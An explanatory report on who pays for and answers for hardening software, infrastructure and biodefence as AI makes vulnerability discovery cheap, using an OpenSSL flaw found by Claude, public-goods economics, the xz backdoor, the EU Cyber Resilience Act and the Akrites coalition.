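# Funding and ownership of AI-driven societal hardening

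## What societal hardening is and why the money for it falls short

Societal hardening means reducing weaknesses in software, infrastructure or public health before anyone exploits them. Interest in it has grown with the abilities of AI systems, which can help an attacker break into a computer network and might one day help someone make a dangerous pathogen. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argued that controlling what AI developers build becomes less feasible as their number grows, and proposed also reducing the harm expected once a given ability has spread. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a later work by one of the same authors, compared the two approaches with climate policy, under which governments cut emissions and also build flood defences. Hardening corresponds to the flood defences. Many writers use the broader term "resilience", which also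 covers recovery after an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

In software, hardening often means repairing shared code. OpenSSL, for example, is a library of encryption code that other programs use to secure connections and check signatures. It is open-source, meaning that anyone may read, use and change it, usually without payment. When its developers fix a flaw, companies that have never funded them become safer too. In local infrastructure, hardening can mean that a town's water utility takes its pump controls off the public internet, replaces old passwords and trains staff to run the plant by hand. Biodefence is the protection of a population against dangerous pathogens. Its measures include protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, according to Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI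 Foundation, the non-profit behind the AI company OpenAI (Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*). Medical countermeasures are vaccines, drugs, tests and protective devices held or developed for use against a biological threat.

### From a flaw to a protected computer

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit. One in OpenSSL, catalogued as CVE-2026-45447, is a good example because nearly every step of its repair is on record.

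Anthropic's AI model Claude found the bug on 28 March 2026, according to the company's case file, *ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2*. The bug was in the OpenSSL code that checks signed messages. If a sender left a particular field empty, OpenSSL released memory that belonged to the program calling it. The program then kept using that memory, which could crash it or, in some settings, let the sender run their own code.

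A flaw that a model finds is only a candidate until somebody checks it. Calif, a security firm working with Anthropic, confirmed the flaw and reported it to OpenSSL's maintainers. Maintainers review changes to an open-source project and release its fixes, often unpaid. OpenSSL (2026) dates the report to 27 April, but Anthropic's file dates it to 28 May. Igor Ustinov, a developer, wrote a patch that removes the vulnerability by adding six lines of code and deleting three. OpenSSL released the patch on 9 June, 73 days after the discovery.

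That repaired the code in the original OpenSSL project. But many computers get OpenSSL with their operating system, and the makers of each system have to adapt the patch to their own versions and distribute it. Red Hat's *Bug 2481898 (CVE-2026-45447)* (2026) lists corrected products from 11 June. At about the same time, Debian's *CVE-2026-45447* page showed fixes for two Debian releases, while an older release and the version under development remained vulnerable. Ubuntu also had a corrected package, but its *USN-8414-1* tells users to restart the computer after updating, so the patch protected only those who installed it and restarted.

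Fixes can also stall earlier. The researcher Roi Nisimi has looked for security fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from the versions people download, which he calls backport gaps. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) describes the search for them as once very hard and now very easy. An attacker can presumably run the same search.

### Public goods, and patches for subscribers

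Downloading the June release of OpenSSL doesn't leave less of it for anyone else, and the OpenSSL project could not easily keep people from getting it. Goods with these two properties are called public goods, and they invite free-riding, which is benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it.

Suppose a year of careful review of a shared software library costs $500,000 and saves each of 10,000 companies $1,000. The review is worth $10 million, twenty times its cost. Yet no single company gains enough to pay for it alone, and each does best if the others pay. The real beneficiaries are similarly scattered. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* mentions hospitals, banks, and telecommunications and transport providers among those who depend on open-source code.

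A supplier can also limit the same patch to paying customers. The June flaw was in OpenSSL's older versions, 1.1.1 and 1.0.2, too, but OpenSSL offered fixes for those to "premium support customers only". It had stopped issuing free fixes for 1.1.1 in September 2023, five years after that version's release, and OpenSSL (2023) gave users the choice of upgrading or buying a support contract. SecurityWeek (2023) put the price at $50,000 a year. Economists call such a patch a club good, because one member's use takes nothing from another's but the supplier can exclude people who do not pay. Similarly, the fix for Ubuntu's 2014 release comes through the company's Ubuntu Pro service, according to OSV's *USN-8414-2*, an entry in a public vulnerability database.

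A good can change from one kind to the other over time. OpenSSL 3.0 received the June patch for free, but under the timetable announced in 2023, its public support was due to end on 7 September 2026.

Charging for patches to old versions does bring in money. OpenSSL's *Sponsorship and Donations* page lists support contracts and sponsorship as ways to fund the library, so customers who stay on old versions help pay for everyone's current one. But some machines stay vulnerable because their owners don't pay, even though another copy of the patch would cost almost nothing, and the damage may spread to other people.

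Such damage is an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not make it. A clinic that neglects its mail server endangers its patients' records as well as its own business. A school that cleans its air protects its pupils and also the grandparents they would have infected, but the school's budget does not reflect the benefit to the grandparents. AI raises the same problem. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that AI's value depends on how much of the benefit remains after the costs of accidents, misuse and wider disruption. A company selling an AI model has much less reason to count an attack on someone else's water supply than to count its own revenue.

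Some gaps have causes other than free-riding. An attack on a town's water utility would mostly harm the town's own residents, but the town may lack the money or expertise to defend against one, even if it understands the danger. Similarly, Zaremba says that large companies can spend heavily on their own cyber defence, while less wealthy organisations will have a much harder time getting AI-ready defences in place quickly enough. The right remedy also depends on whether the defence is a weakest-link good, which is only as strong as its least protected part, or a best-shot good, where the single best effort determines how well everyone is protected.

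### What AI changes

Finding software flaws has become cheap and fast, but checking them, fixing them and installing the fixes have not kept up. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had found 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, about 94 per cent of those reviewed. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step and says that many confirmed flaws have not yet gone to maintainers because it lacks the capacity to report them.

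A message in the mailing-list archive of Openwall (2026) preserves the figures for 22 May, which allows a comparison.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Findings patched upstream | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, while the number without one roughly tripled. About 1,450 reports had received no reply. The number without a patch overstates how many flaws remain open. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those will be false alarms. Others are too recent for anyone to have dealt with. The number of patches overstates how well the world's computers are protected, because it counts fixes made upstream whether or not anyone has installed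 them.

In August, OpenSSL's team said its security inbox had gone from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that he could hardly manage the Linux kernel's private security list any more because people using the same AI tools kept sending in flaws that others had already reported. Someone has to spend time recognising each duplicate. OpenSSL's June notice lists similar duplicates, which may or may not have involved AI: three parties separately reported one memory error within a fortnight, and four reported another flaw between March and May.

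Better filtering helps, but it takes labour. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by Microsoft and the code-hosting company GitHub in which staff and tools turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

AI can write patches as well as find flaws, which will probably ease the burden eventually, but for now people still have to review the patches. Keith Hoodlet co-wrote a study of AI-written security patches in which about half did not work. He discusses the result with Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. In *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) relays a similar warning from authors at the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals. They warn that coding tools add review work for maintainers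 while many projects have no reliable funding for upkeep.

Meanwhile, delay has become more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack. Developers have long relied on a quiet period to give users time to update. Under the convention Anthropic describes, people who find a vulnerability keep the details private for 90 days after discovery, or for around 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. But a published patch is itself a clue, so if Madhavapeddy is right, a hospital that takes six weeks to install one runs a greater risk than it did a few years ago.

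Funders can easily pay for more scanning, and it produces impressive totals. But without money for the later steps, more scanning may mainly lengthen the maintainers' queue.

### Who pays, who does the work and who answers for it

Several groups might pay for those later steps. Governments pay through grants and agency budgets. The US programme Gold Eagle, launched in July 2026 to receive and patch vulnerabilities, draws on existing federal resources, according to the White House. Companies that rely on the same software can contribute to pooled industry funds. Poireault counted at least five new industry projects and coalitions for open-source security within two months of 2026, though not all of them are funds. AI developers give cash, access to their models and usage credits, which let recipients use a paid model for free up to a set amount. Through Project Glasswing, for instance, Anthropic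 has used its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in widely used software. Philanthropists make grants. When Zaremba wrote, the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, though that sum also covers the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Insurers have a reason to pay for prevention, or to require it, because they avoid claims when attacks fail. International funds collect money from richer countries to protect countries that cannot afford to protect themselves.

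Paying for a defence, doing the work and being answerable if nobody does it are separate responsibilities. In the OpenSSL case, Anthropic supplied the model and engaged the firm that checked the finding, and Ustinov wrote the patch. Support customers and sponsors fund the wider project, and the OpenSSL Foundation's *Our Supporters* page lists donors of $100,000 or more alongside companies that give tools instead of money. A hospital running the software has to install the update, and its patients can reasonably blame the hospital if it doesn't. It is much harder to say whom they could have blamed if nobody had ever looked for the flaw.

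Confusing these questions leads to bad spending. Quincy Castro, head of security at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used advanced AI models to find vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix". The banks could pay for repairs but lacked people able to make them. Quintin (2026) asks corporations for people as well as money in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation after serious flaws came to light in the web language PHP. The reverse mistake is to make someone answerable without providing the means to do the work, as a law can do by requiring a small utility to secure its pumps but giving it no engineers.

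### Why the timing matters

The first AI system with a dangerous ability is expensive to build, and few people have access to it. The cost of matching that ability then falls quickly. Within a couple of years, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer, when defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do and have a limited time to prepare. Her suggestions for using it include stockpiling protective equipment and helping infrastructure operators rework their security.

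Some people want to use current AI systems to strengthen defences before more powerful systems arrive. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes defensive technology under the label d/acc. According to Big Think, the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized and democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. The essay *Cognitive assets and defensive acceleration* applies the idea to AI developers, arguing that they should devote a significant part of their systems' work to defence.

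Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short or the repairs too difficult, and she does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control. Zaremba observes that societies took millennia to make fire safe and decades to make electricity safe, but they have only years to do so for AI. Public budgets were not designed for that pace. A grant programme that needs eighteen months to make its first payment would use up three quarters of a two-year buffer.

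Next year's tools will probably find more flaws for less money, which is a reason to delay scanning but a poor reason to delay training maintainers, replacing old pump controls or building the capacity to make vaccines. Better software will do little to shorten some of those jobs, and a town that starts after an attack is too late to protect itself from it.

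## Finding out why a given defence goes unpaid

Suppose 200 firms use the same software library, and a flaw in it costs each of them an expected $2,000 a year (the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability). Repairing the flaw would cost $100,000, or $500 per firm if they split it equally, and would save them $400,000 in total in the first year. But the flaw goes unrepaired, because a firm that paid for the whole repair would spend $100,000 to save $2,000 a year, and a firm that contributed $500 on its own would not get a repair.

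If one of the firms, say a payments company, instead has an expected loss of $120,000, it will pay for the whole repair and come out $20,000 ahead, while the other 199 firms get $398,000 worth of protection for free. The economist Mancur Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". Olson (2008) argues in *collective action* that once the member with the most at stake has bought as much as it wants, the others have no reason to buy any.

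The payments company will still buy too little code review. If a further $50,000 of review would save it $30,000 and save each of the 199 other firms $200, the review would be worth $69,800 in all, but nobody would pay for it. A public funder should therefore pay for the further review and leave the first repair to the company, since a grant for that repair would mostly replace the company's own money (crowding out).

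The larger the group, the less a member gains from acting alone. Olson points out that a member who acts for everyone keeps a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, and a millionth in a group of a million. Members of a small group can also bargain, because each notices what the others do. Large groups need selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has paid. Professional associations, for example, offer their members certification, referrals and insurance. OpenSSL's support contracts work similarly.

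### How separate efforts add up

In the library example it makes no difference whose money pays for the repair. Other defences depend heavily on who makes the effort. Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, distinguished three cases in 1983, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer systems. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of the n members and X is the protection they all get, then:

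- for a total-effort good, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- for a weakest-link good, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)
- for a best-shot good, X = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

Varian gives the example of a walled city. The strength of a single wall may depend on the combined work of all its builders, or on the height of its lowest point. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest may matter.

Many real defences lie between these cases. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) gives a formula for those between total effort and weakest link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight that falls as the contributions rise, and adds the results. Suppose three county offices spend two, five and eight days a month on security, and the weights are 1, ½ and ¼. Protection is then 2 + 2.5 + 2 = 6.5. One more day of work adds a full unit at the weakest office but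 only a quarter of a unit at the strongest. A funder rarely knows the weights exactly, but even a rough guess shows where the next day of work would add the most protection.

### Who does the work, and who should

In Varian's model, each organisation chooses its effort x to maximise v × P(X) − c × x, where v is the value it gets from a working system, P(X) is the probability that the system works, and c is the cost of one unit of effort.

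Suppose a bank would lose $8 million if a shared system failed. Its staff don't know the code, so each unit of effort to protect the system costs it $2 million. A software firm would lose only $2 million, but it knows the code and pays $1 million a unit. Let the probability of failure be e^(−X), where X is the total effort, so that each unit removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. An organisation acting alone then stops when the probability of failure has fallen to c/v, its cost per unit of effort divided by its loss from a failure. This is 25 per cent for the bank and 50 per cent for the software firm.

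| | If each decides for itself | Best for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | System works 75% of the time; the bank does all the work | 90%; the software firm does all the work |
| Weakest link | At most 50%; both make equal efforts | 70%; both make equal efforts |

In the total-effort case, the bank wants more protection than the software firm does, so it provides everything and the firm free-rides. Together they have $10 million at stake, which justifies more protection than the bank provides, and the firm could do the work at half the bank's cost. Varian proves that, in general, there is always too little effort and sometimes the wrong party makes it. He treats best-shot goods as equivalent to the total-effort case, with one organisation doing everything. In practice, two organisations may each wait for the other to pay, even if either would pay if it had to.

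His remedy is to fine whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, by an amount equal to the losses that a failure causes everyone else. The software firm would owe $8 million if the system failed, and would then choose the 90 per cent level on its own. By the same arithmetic, a subsidy covering 80 per cent of the firm's costs would have the same effect and cost about $1.8 million. The bank could also hire the software firm. At $1 million per unit of work, it would buy enough to keep the system running 87.5 per cent of the time, which closes most of the gap without public money. So an early question should be whether the people who want a repair can easily pay the people who can make it.

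Weakest-link goods need a different remedy. Neither organisation gains by making more effort than the other, so both stop where the software firm stops. Any lower level is also stable, including no effort. Giving money to the bank achieves nothing, but paying 40 per cent of the software firm's costs can bring both up to the 70 per cent level, because the bank is willing to match it. Varian shows that making an organisation liable for every failure does not in general produce the right effort here. A negligence rule works better because a court sets a standard of due care, and anyone who falls short pays the other side's losses. The standard also gives everyone the same level to aim for.

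If some members can do the work more easily than others, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it easy, which helps a total-effort good. It is also more likely to include a very weak member, which harms a weakest-link good. Varian finds that if members are identical, total effort stays the same as the group grows, although the ideal amount rises. In that case, when a software library gains a thousand users, more review would be worthwhile, but the total amount of review stays the same.

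The order in which organisations commit also matters. If the bank can credibly announce first that it will pay nothing, the software firm will do the work up to its own 50 per cent level. This leaves the bank about $0.8 million better off and the system less reliable. For total-effort goods, Varian advises having the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost move first. For weakest-link goods, a visible first move helps because whoever makes it can expect the others to match it.

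### When a neighbour's weakness spoils the investment

In Varian's model, organisations choose how much effort to make, whereas Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied a yes-or-no decision. In their example, an airline decides whether to screen its passengers' bags, knowing that a bomb could also arrive in a bag from another airline that does not screen. Kunreuther and Heal say that computer networks have a similar structure.

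This example has two firms with linked networks and uses the paper's illustrative figures, treated as thousands of dollars. A successful attack costs a firm 1,000. Without protection, a firm has a 20 per cent chance of a direct attack. An unprotected neighbour adds a 10 per cent chance of an attack through the link. Protection costs 185 and stops only the direct attack. The table gives the expected cost to the first firm, then to the second.

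| | Second firm invests | Second firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm invests** | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| **First firm does not** | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

If the second firm invests, the first should too, because it spends 185 to avoid an expected loss of 200. If the second does not, investing costs the first firm 285 (the 185 plus an expected loss of 100 from the remaining risk), while doing nothing costs 280. That figure is 280 rather than 300 because the model assumes that a second attack on a ruined system does no further damage. Each firm therefore does best by copying the other, so two firms that start without protection stay unprotected, although each would save 95 if both invested.

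The remedy depends on the price of protection. Below 180, each firm invests regardless of what its neighbour does. Between 180 and 200, a believable promise from one firm would persuade the other to invest. A grant of slightly more than 5 to one firm would also work, since that firm would then invest regardless and its neighbour would follow. Between 200 and 280, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain if both invested, but each would rather not invest even if the other does. Promises don't work at these prices, so the firms need a rule or a continuing subsidy. Above 280, protection costs the two firms more than it saves them.

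Larger networks get stuck without protection more easily when the threat can spread. A bomb explodes only once, so the most an airline would pay for screening when nobody else screens hardly changes with the number of airlines, from 180 with two to 180.9 with ten. A computer virus can copy itself to every machine, so in Kunreuther and Heal's version for computers, the most a firm would pay for protection when nobody else is protected falls to 200 × 0.9^(n−1) in a network of n firms. This is 180 for two firms, about 77 for ten and about 1 for fifty. The limit rises as others invest. If protection costs 150 in a network of ten, seven firms have to invest before the remaining three find it worthwhile.

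A funder may not have to pay all seven if some members endanger the rest more than others do. *Interdependent Security: A General Model* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) gives an example with three airlines, where the third is the main danger to the other two. Screening costs each of those two 85, but they would pay at most 63 each while the third does nothing. If the third invests, at a cost of 200, the other two would pay up to 90 each, so they invest as well. Expected costs then fall from 433 to 85 for each of the first two and from 352 to 200 for the third, so the first two could afford to pay the third to start.

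The first grant should therefore go to the member whose failure would harm others most, who may not be the member with the most to lose. Heal and Kunreuther also argue that the cheapest group to persuade is the smallest one whose investment would lead everyone else to invest. But their proof only rules out groups that would still succeed without one of their members. Two members who are cheap to persuade can sometimes have the same effect as one who is expensive, so a funder should still compare the cost of different groups.

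Tipping, in which a few early investments lead others to follow, works only when protection is partial. A perfectly effective vaccine protects people whatever their neighbours do, and each person who takes it lowers the risk to those who have not. Research has a similar effect, because a firm that can learn from a rival's discovery has less reason to pay for its own. Heal and Kunreuther show that in both cases early investment makes later investment less attractive, so a funder who pays for the first few cannot expect the rest to follow.

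### Four defences and their remedies

Asking an organisation what it would do if everyone else had already paid can help show why it hasn't. If it would pay too, the group has a coordination problem, and a standard or a joint commitment may be enough. If it would rely on the others' spending instead, it is free-riding. If it would like to pay but cannot, it needs money or engineers.

| Defence | What sets the level of protection | Why the money may not come | Remedy that fits |
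|---|---|---|---|
| Shared software library | Total review, then one correct patch | Each user gains too little, or waits for the largest user | Pooled money for people who know the code |
| County computer network | Mostly the weakest offices | A neighbour's weakness reduces the value of spending, and some offices cannot pay | A minimum standard, with money and staff for offices below it |
| Vaccine platform | The best platform available | Each country can wait for another to develop it | One large funder or a few, with terms of access agreed in advance |
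| Outbreak surveillance | Mostly the places with the least testing | A place pays for warnings that largely benefit others | Outside money for the places with the least testing |

The library's lack of funding and its users' failure to install the patch need separate diagnoses, because paying maintainers doesn't get the patch installed. A user who doesn't install it may endanger only itself, or may give an attacker a way into others' systems.

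A standard for the county network needs a means of enforcement. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that don't. A county could similarly disconnect an office that failed to meet the standard, though disconnecting an emergency call centre would be hard to justify. The weakest offices would need help before the county enforced the standard this way.

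A vaccine platform is a tested method of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new pathogen. One good platform can serve the whole world, so forty small national programmes may achieve less than one large one. Nobody knows beforehand which platform will suit the next pathogen, so there is reason to fund several strong candidates. Getting people vaccinated is a separate problem, where the total number of people who take the vaccine matters.

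Surveillance is harder to classify. A single excellent laboratory can identify a new virus for everyone, but only after somebody has collected a sample. An outbreak that starts where nobody tests can spread undetected until it reaches a place that does. Hirshleifer's weighted formula probably describes this better than a pure weakest link, since good testing elsewhere still shortens the delay before detection. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds that, for such "weaker-link" goods, countries can set up self-enforcing arrangements that leave them better off than acting separately would.

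### When people pay more than the models predict

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", because it implies that self-interested people in a large group will give nothing unless someone compels or rewards them. Laboratory experiments contradict the literal version. In a typical public-goods game, four players each receive $10 and decide how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. A player who puts in $10 gets back only $4, although the group as a whole gains $6, so a purely selfish player who understood the game would contribute nothing.

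In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West combined data from 237 such games, with 17,940 participants in total. Players contributed an average of 49 per cent of their money in the first round, and the average then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round.

Researchers disagree about why players give less as public-goods games go on. On one view, most people are willing to give if others do, and they cut back when they see free-riders. Burton-Chellew and West think that many players are simply confused at first and then learn which choices earn them the most. They tested this by having people play without knowing that others were involved. In the groups where players could most easily see the effect of their own choices, contributions fell from 46 to 15 per cent of their money over 16 rounds. Players also gave only about 66 per cent at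 the start of games in which giving everything would have made them richest. Other studies, however, have put the share of confused players at 4 to 10 per cent. On either view, a successful first appeal for money is weak evidence that the donors will still be giving in year five.

Penalties can keep contributions high. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), players could pay to punish free-riders. They did so even when they gained nothing by it, and the groups reached almost complete cooperation. The expected length of the relationship may also matter. *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* reports that contributions approach zero as players near a known final round, whereas in theory a game with no fixed end can sustain full cooperation. A dozen banks whose security chiefs meet every month are therefore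 better placed to fund a shared defence than 200 firms that have never heard of one another. Published donor lists, like the OpenSSL Foundation's, may supply a little pressure to contribute where it is missing.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that people in laboratory experiments free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods, as the theory predicts. Voluntary agreements therefore look more promising for a county network than for a vaccine platform, provided the weaker offices can afford to take part.

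Pessimism can help too. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) models two players who are both safe if either one's safeguard works. Suppose safety is worth $1 million to each, and a safeguard costs $1 million multiplied by the square of its probability of working. Players who count on each other choose safeguards that work a third of the time, which protects them 56 per cent of the time. If each instead assumes that the other will do nothing, they choose safeguards that work half the time, which protects them 75 per cent of the time and leaves both better off despite the higher cost.

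### Attackers who choose their targets

The basic model of interdependent security treats the chance of an attack as fixed, like the chance of a fire, but a deliberate attacker can respond to the defences. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) extends the model to deliberate attackers, and notes that such games can be hard to build because they require knowing the likelihood of an attack beforehand.

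A visible burglar alarm can protect the house that has it by sending the burglar next door. Kunreuther and Heal contrast this with LoJack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so it deters car theft in general. They cite research by Ayres and Levitt, which found that one more LoJack in a high-crime area had a social benefit of up to 15 times its cost, and that the buyer received less than a tenth of that benefit. Owners therefore have good reason to buy visible alarms, even where the alarms only move crime around, but too little reason to buy the hidden device that reduces it.

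Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) model a similar "weakest-target" game for computer security, in which organisations can spend on protection or on insuring themselves. When attackers look for the easiest victim, a grant that secures nine clinics may send them all to the tenth. The nine will report fewer attacks, and a funder who looks only at them will overestimate the benefit. Heal and Kunreuther find that the growing danger to those without protection gives them a stronger reason to invest, which makes it easier to tip the whole group into investing. This partly offsets the problem, provided the tenth clinic can pay.

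Varian compares the attacker's and defender's costs, each relative to what that side stands to gain. If defence is cheaper by this measure, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to deter attacks. If attack is cheaper, the defender spends up to its limit and the attacker continues anyway. AI tools that find flaws lower the cost for both sides, so the outcome depends on whose cost falls further.

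## Deciding who is responsible for a system nobody owns

Varian would fine or subsidise whoever can reduce a risk most cheaply. For open-source software, that is usually a maintainer, and most maintainers have promised users nothing. The MIT licence, one of the most common, provides software "as is", with no warranty, and excludes the developers' liability for damage. OpenSSL's current licence has similar terms. These terms are reasonable, since few people would give code away if doing so could get them sued.

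These licences also let anyone repair a copy, but outsiders cannot publish the repair under the project's name. Most computers fetch updates by name from a particular source, where only a few account holders can publish. A bank's engineers can fix a library for the bank in an afternoon, but everyone else keeps downloading the flawed version until a maintainer accepts the change.

Foundations often do not own the projects they appear to own. A foundation may hold a project's trademark, raise money and employ some of its developers, while maintainers it cannot instruct make the decisions about the code. A grant to such a foundation pays for working time but does not guarantee that the maintainers will make the decision the funder wants.

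Users often don't know what they depend on, because programs contain libraries that contain other libraries. After a serious flaw in the logging library Log4j became public in December 2021, one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that studied major incidents. A large company wrote to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, and gave him 24 hours to answer questions about Log4j. Curl doesn't use Log4j, and the company had never paid him. Stenberg offered to answer once the company signed a support contract.

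### One exhausted maintainer

Most Linux systems include xz, a data compression library and set of tools. Lasse Collin, a Finnish developer, had maintained it for years when, in spring 2022, several people, probably using false names, complained on the project's mailing list about his slow pace and pressed him to appoint another maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that xz was an unpaid hobby. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful patches since late 2021. Collin gradually gave this person more authority, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

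In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of xz containing a backdoor. On some Linux systems it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that his logins were taking about half a second longer, traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test and development versions of several Linux systems, including Debian and Fedora, but few machines in everyday use.

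Money might have helped Collin, but he also needed a trustworthy colleague, and the person who offered to help was the attacker. So a funder who wants to relieve a tired maintainer should offer someone whose identity the maintainer can check, and pay for a second person to review each release. Xz depended on one man, but none of the companies around the world that shipped it had to find that out.

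### Duties on those who sell products

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes sellers responsible for the open-source parts of their products. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, although medical devices and cars have their own rules. The Act calls the company responsible for such a product its manufacturer, even if the product is only software. A manufacturer must check the open-source parts it uses, keep a list of at least the top-level ones, and deal with vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. If it finds a flaw in an open-source part, it must tell whoever maintains that part, and if it writes a fix, it must share the code with them. Regulators can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

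Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the reporting duties start on 11 September 2026. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting duties also cover products already on the market. The other duties, including the duty to share fixes, start on 11 December 2027 and mostly apply to products sold from then on.

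Volunteers who publish code without selling it fall outside the Act. The Act creates a category with lighter duties, the "open-source software steward", for organisations that support them. A steward is a legal entity, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Many foundations will probably qualify. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with regulators and report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, but regulators cannot fine them.

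Suppose forty router makers build the same compression library into their products. Once the full duties apply, each maker must deal with any flaw in the library, even if the library's maintainer never responds and its licence offers no warranty. It makes sense to give the makers this duty because they earn money from the routers and can include the cost of repairs in the price.

But the Act does not require the forty to jointly fund review before anyone finds a flaw. Each can wait for another's free patch and comply by installing it promptly. They may also send the maintainer forty reports of the same flaw, or forty letters like the one Stenberg received. The maintainer doesn't have to accept any of their fixes. A bank that runs the library only on its own servers sells no product, so the Act imposes no duty on it. Product liability law separately determines whether an injured customer can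 claim damages.

### A shared responder

Akrites, a coalition for repairing open-source software, was set up partly to spare maintainers those forty reports. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced it on 25 June with about twenty founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Citi and JPMorganChase. Members share a security response team and a process for disclosing flaws. According to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026), each member must lend one to ten engineers and pay a fee based on its membership tier. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund, provides seed money, though the launch announcement gives no amount.

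The response team takes in reports, removes duplicates and false alarms, prepares repairs and then coordinates disclosure. Its director, Francis Perron (2026), told a security mailing list that by default the team will have a patch ready before it discloses anything, and will try to involve maintainers early in writing it. Bigger projects can keep their own reporting procedures. If this works, a maintainer will have one tested proposal to review instead of several raw findings.

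The founders also promise that Akrites will be the "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer, and will provide fixes to the latest version. Some developers took this as a threat. One of them, Eli Schwartz, had heard that Akrites would publish its own version of any project that did not fix its software "fast enough". David Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, answered in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that the promise applies only where there is no active maintainer.

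Wheeler's correction is fair, but it also shows how little the promise covers. In 2022 xz had an active maintainer, so the promise would not have helped Collin. It also does not cover older versions, so a hospital running one would still have to upgrade or pay someone. Somebody must also decide when a maintainer counts as inactive. That decision is sensitive because it can give someone control of a trusted package's releases, which is what the xz attacker wanted. Users have no way to enforce the promise if the members lose interest.

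In August Akrites was still testing its tools. Christopher Robinson, its chief technology officer, told Poireault that he had already received thousands of reports, about 30 per cent of them duplicates, and expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September. Akrites' founders say in their open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, that they will measure success by patches installed rather than patches published. This is the right measure, but a demanding one, because Akrites controls few of the computers that need the patches.

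Jonathan Corbet, a Linux developer and journalist, doubts that keeping flaws secret until they are fixed still makes sense. He argues that a flaw AI models can find is not secret, and that treating it as secret may only slow the repair. Robinson's figure gives him some support, because each duplicate report describes a flaw that was found more than once. But if 30 per cent of the reports are duplicates, the reports they repeat make up at most another 30 per cent. At least 40 per cent therefore concern flaws that nobody else had reported to Akrites. Attackers may have found some of these too, but publishing them all before they are fixed would reveal the rest.

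### Repairs for paying customers

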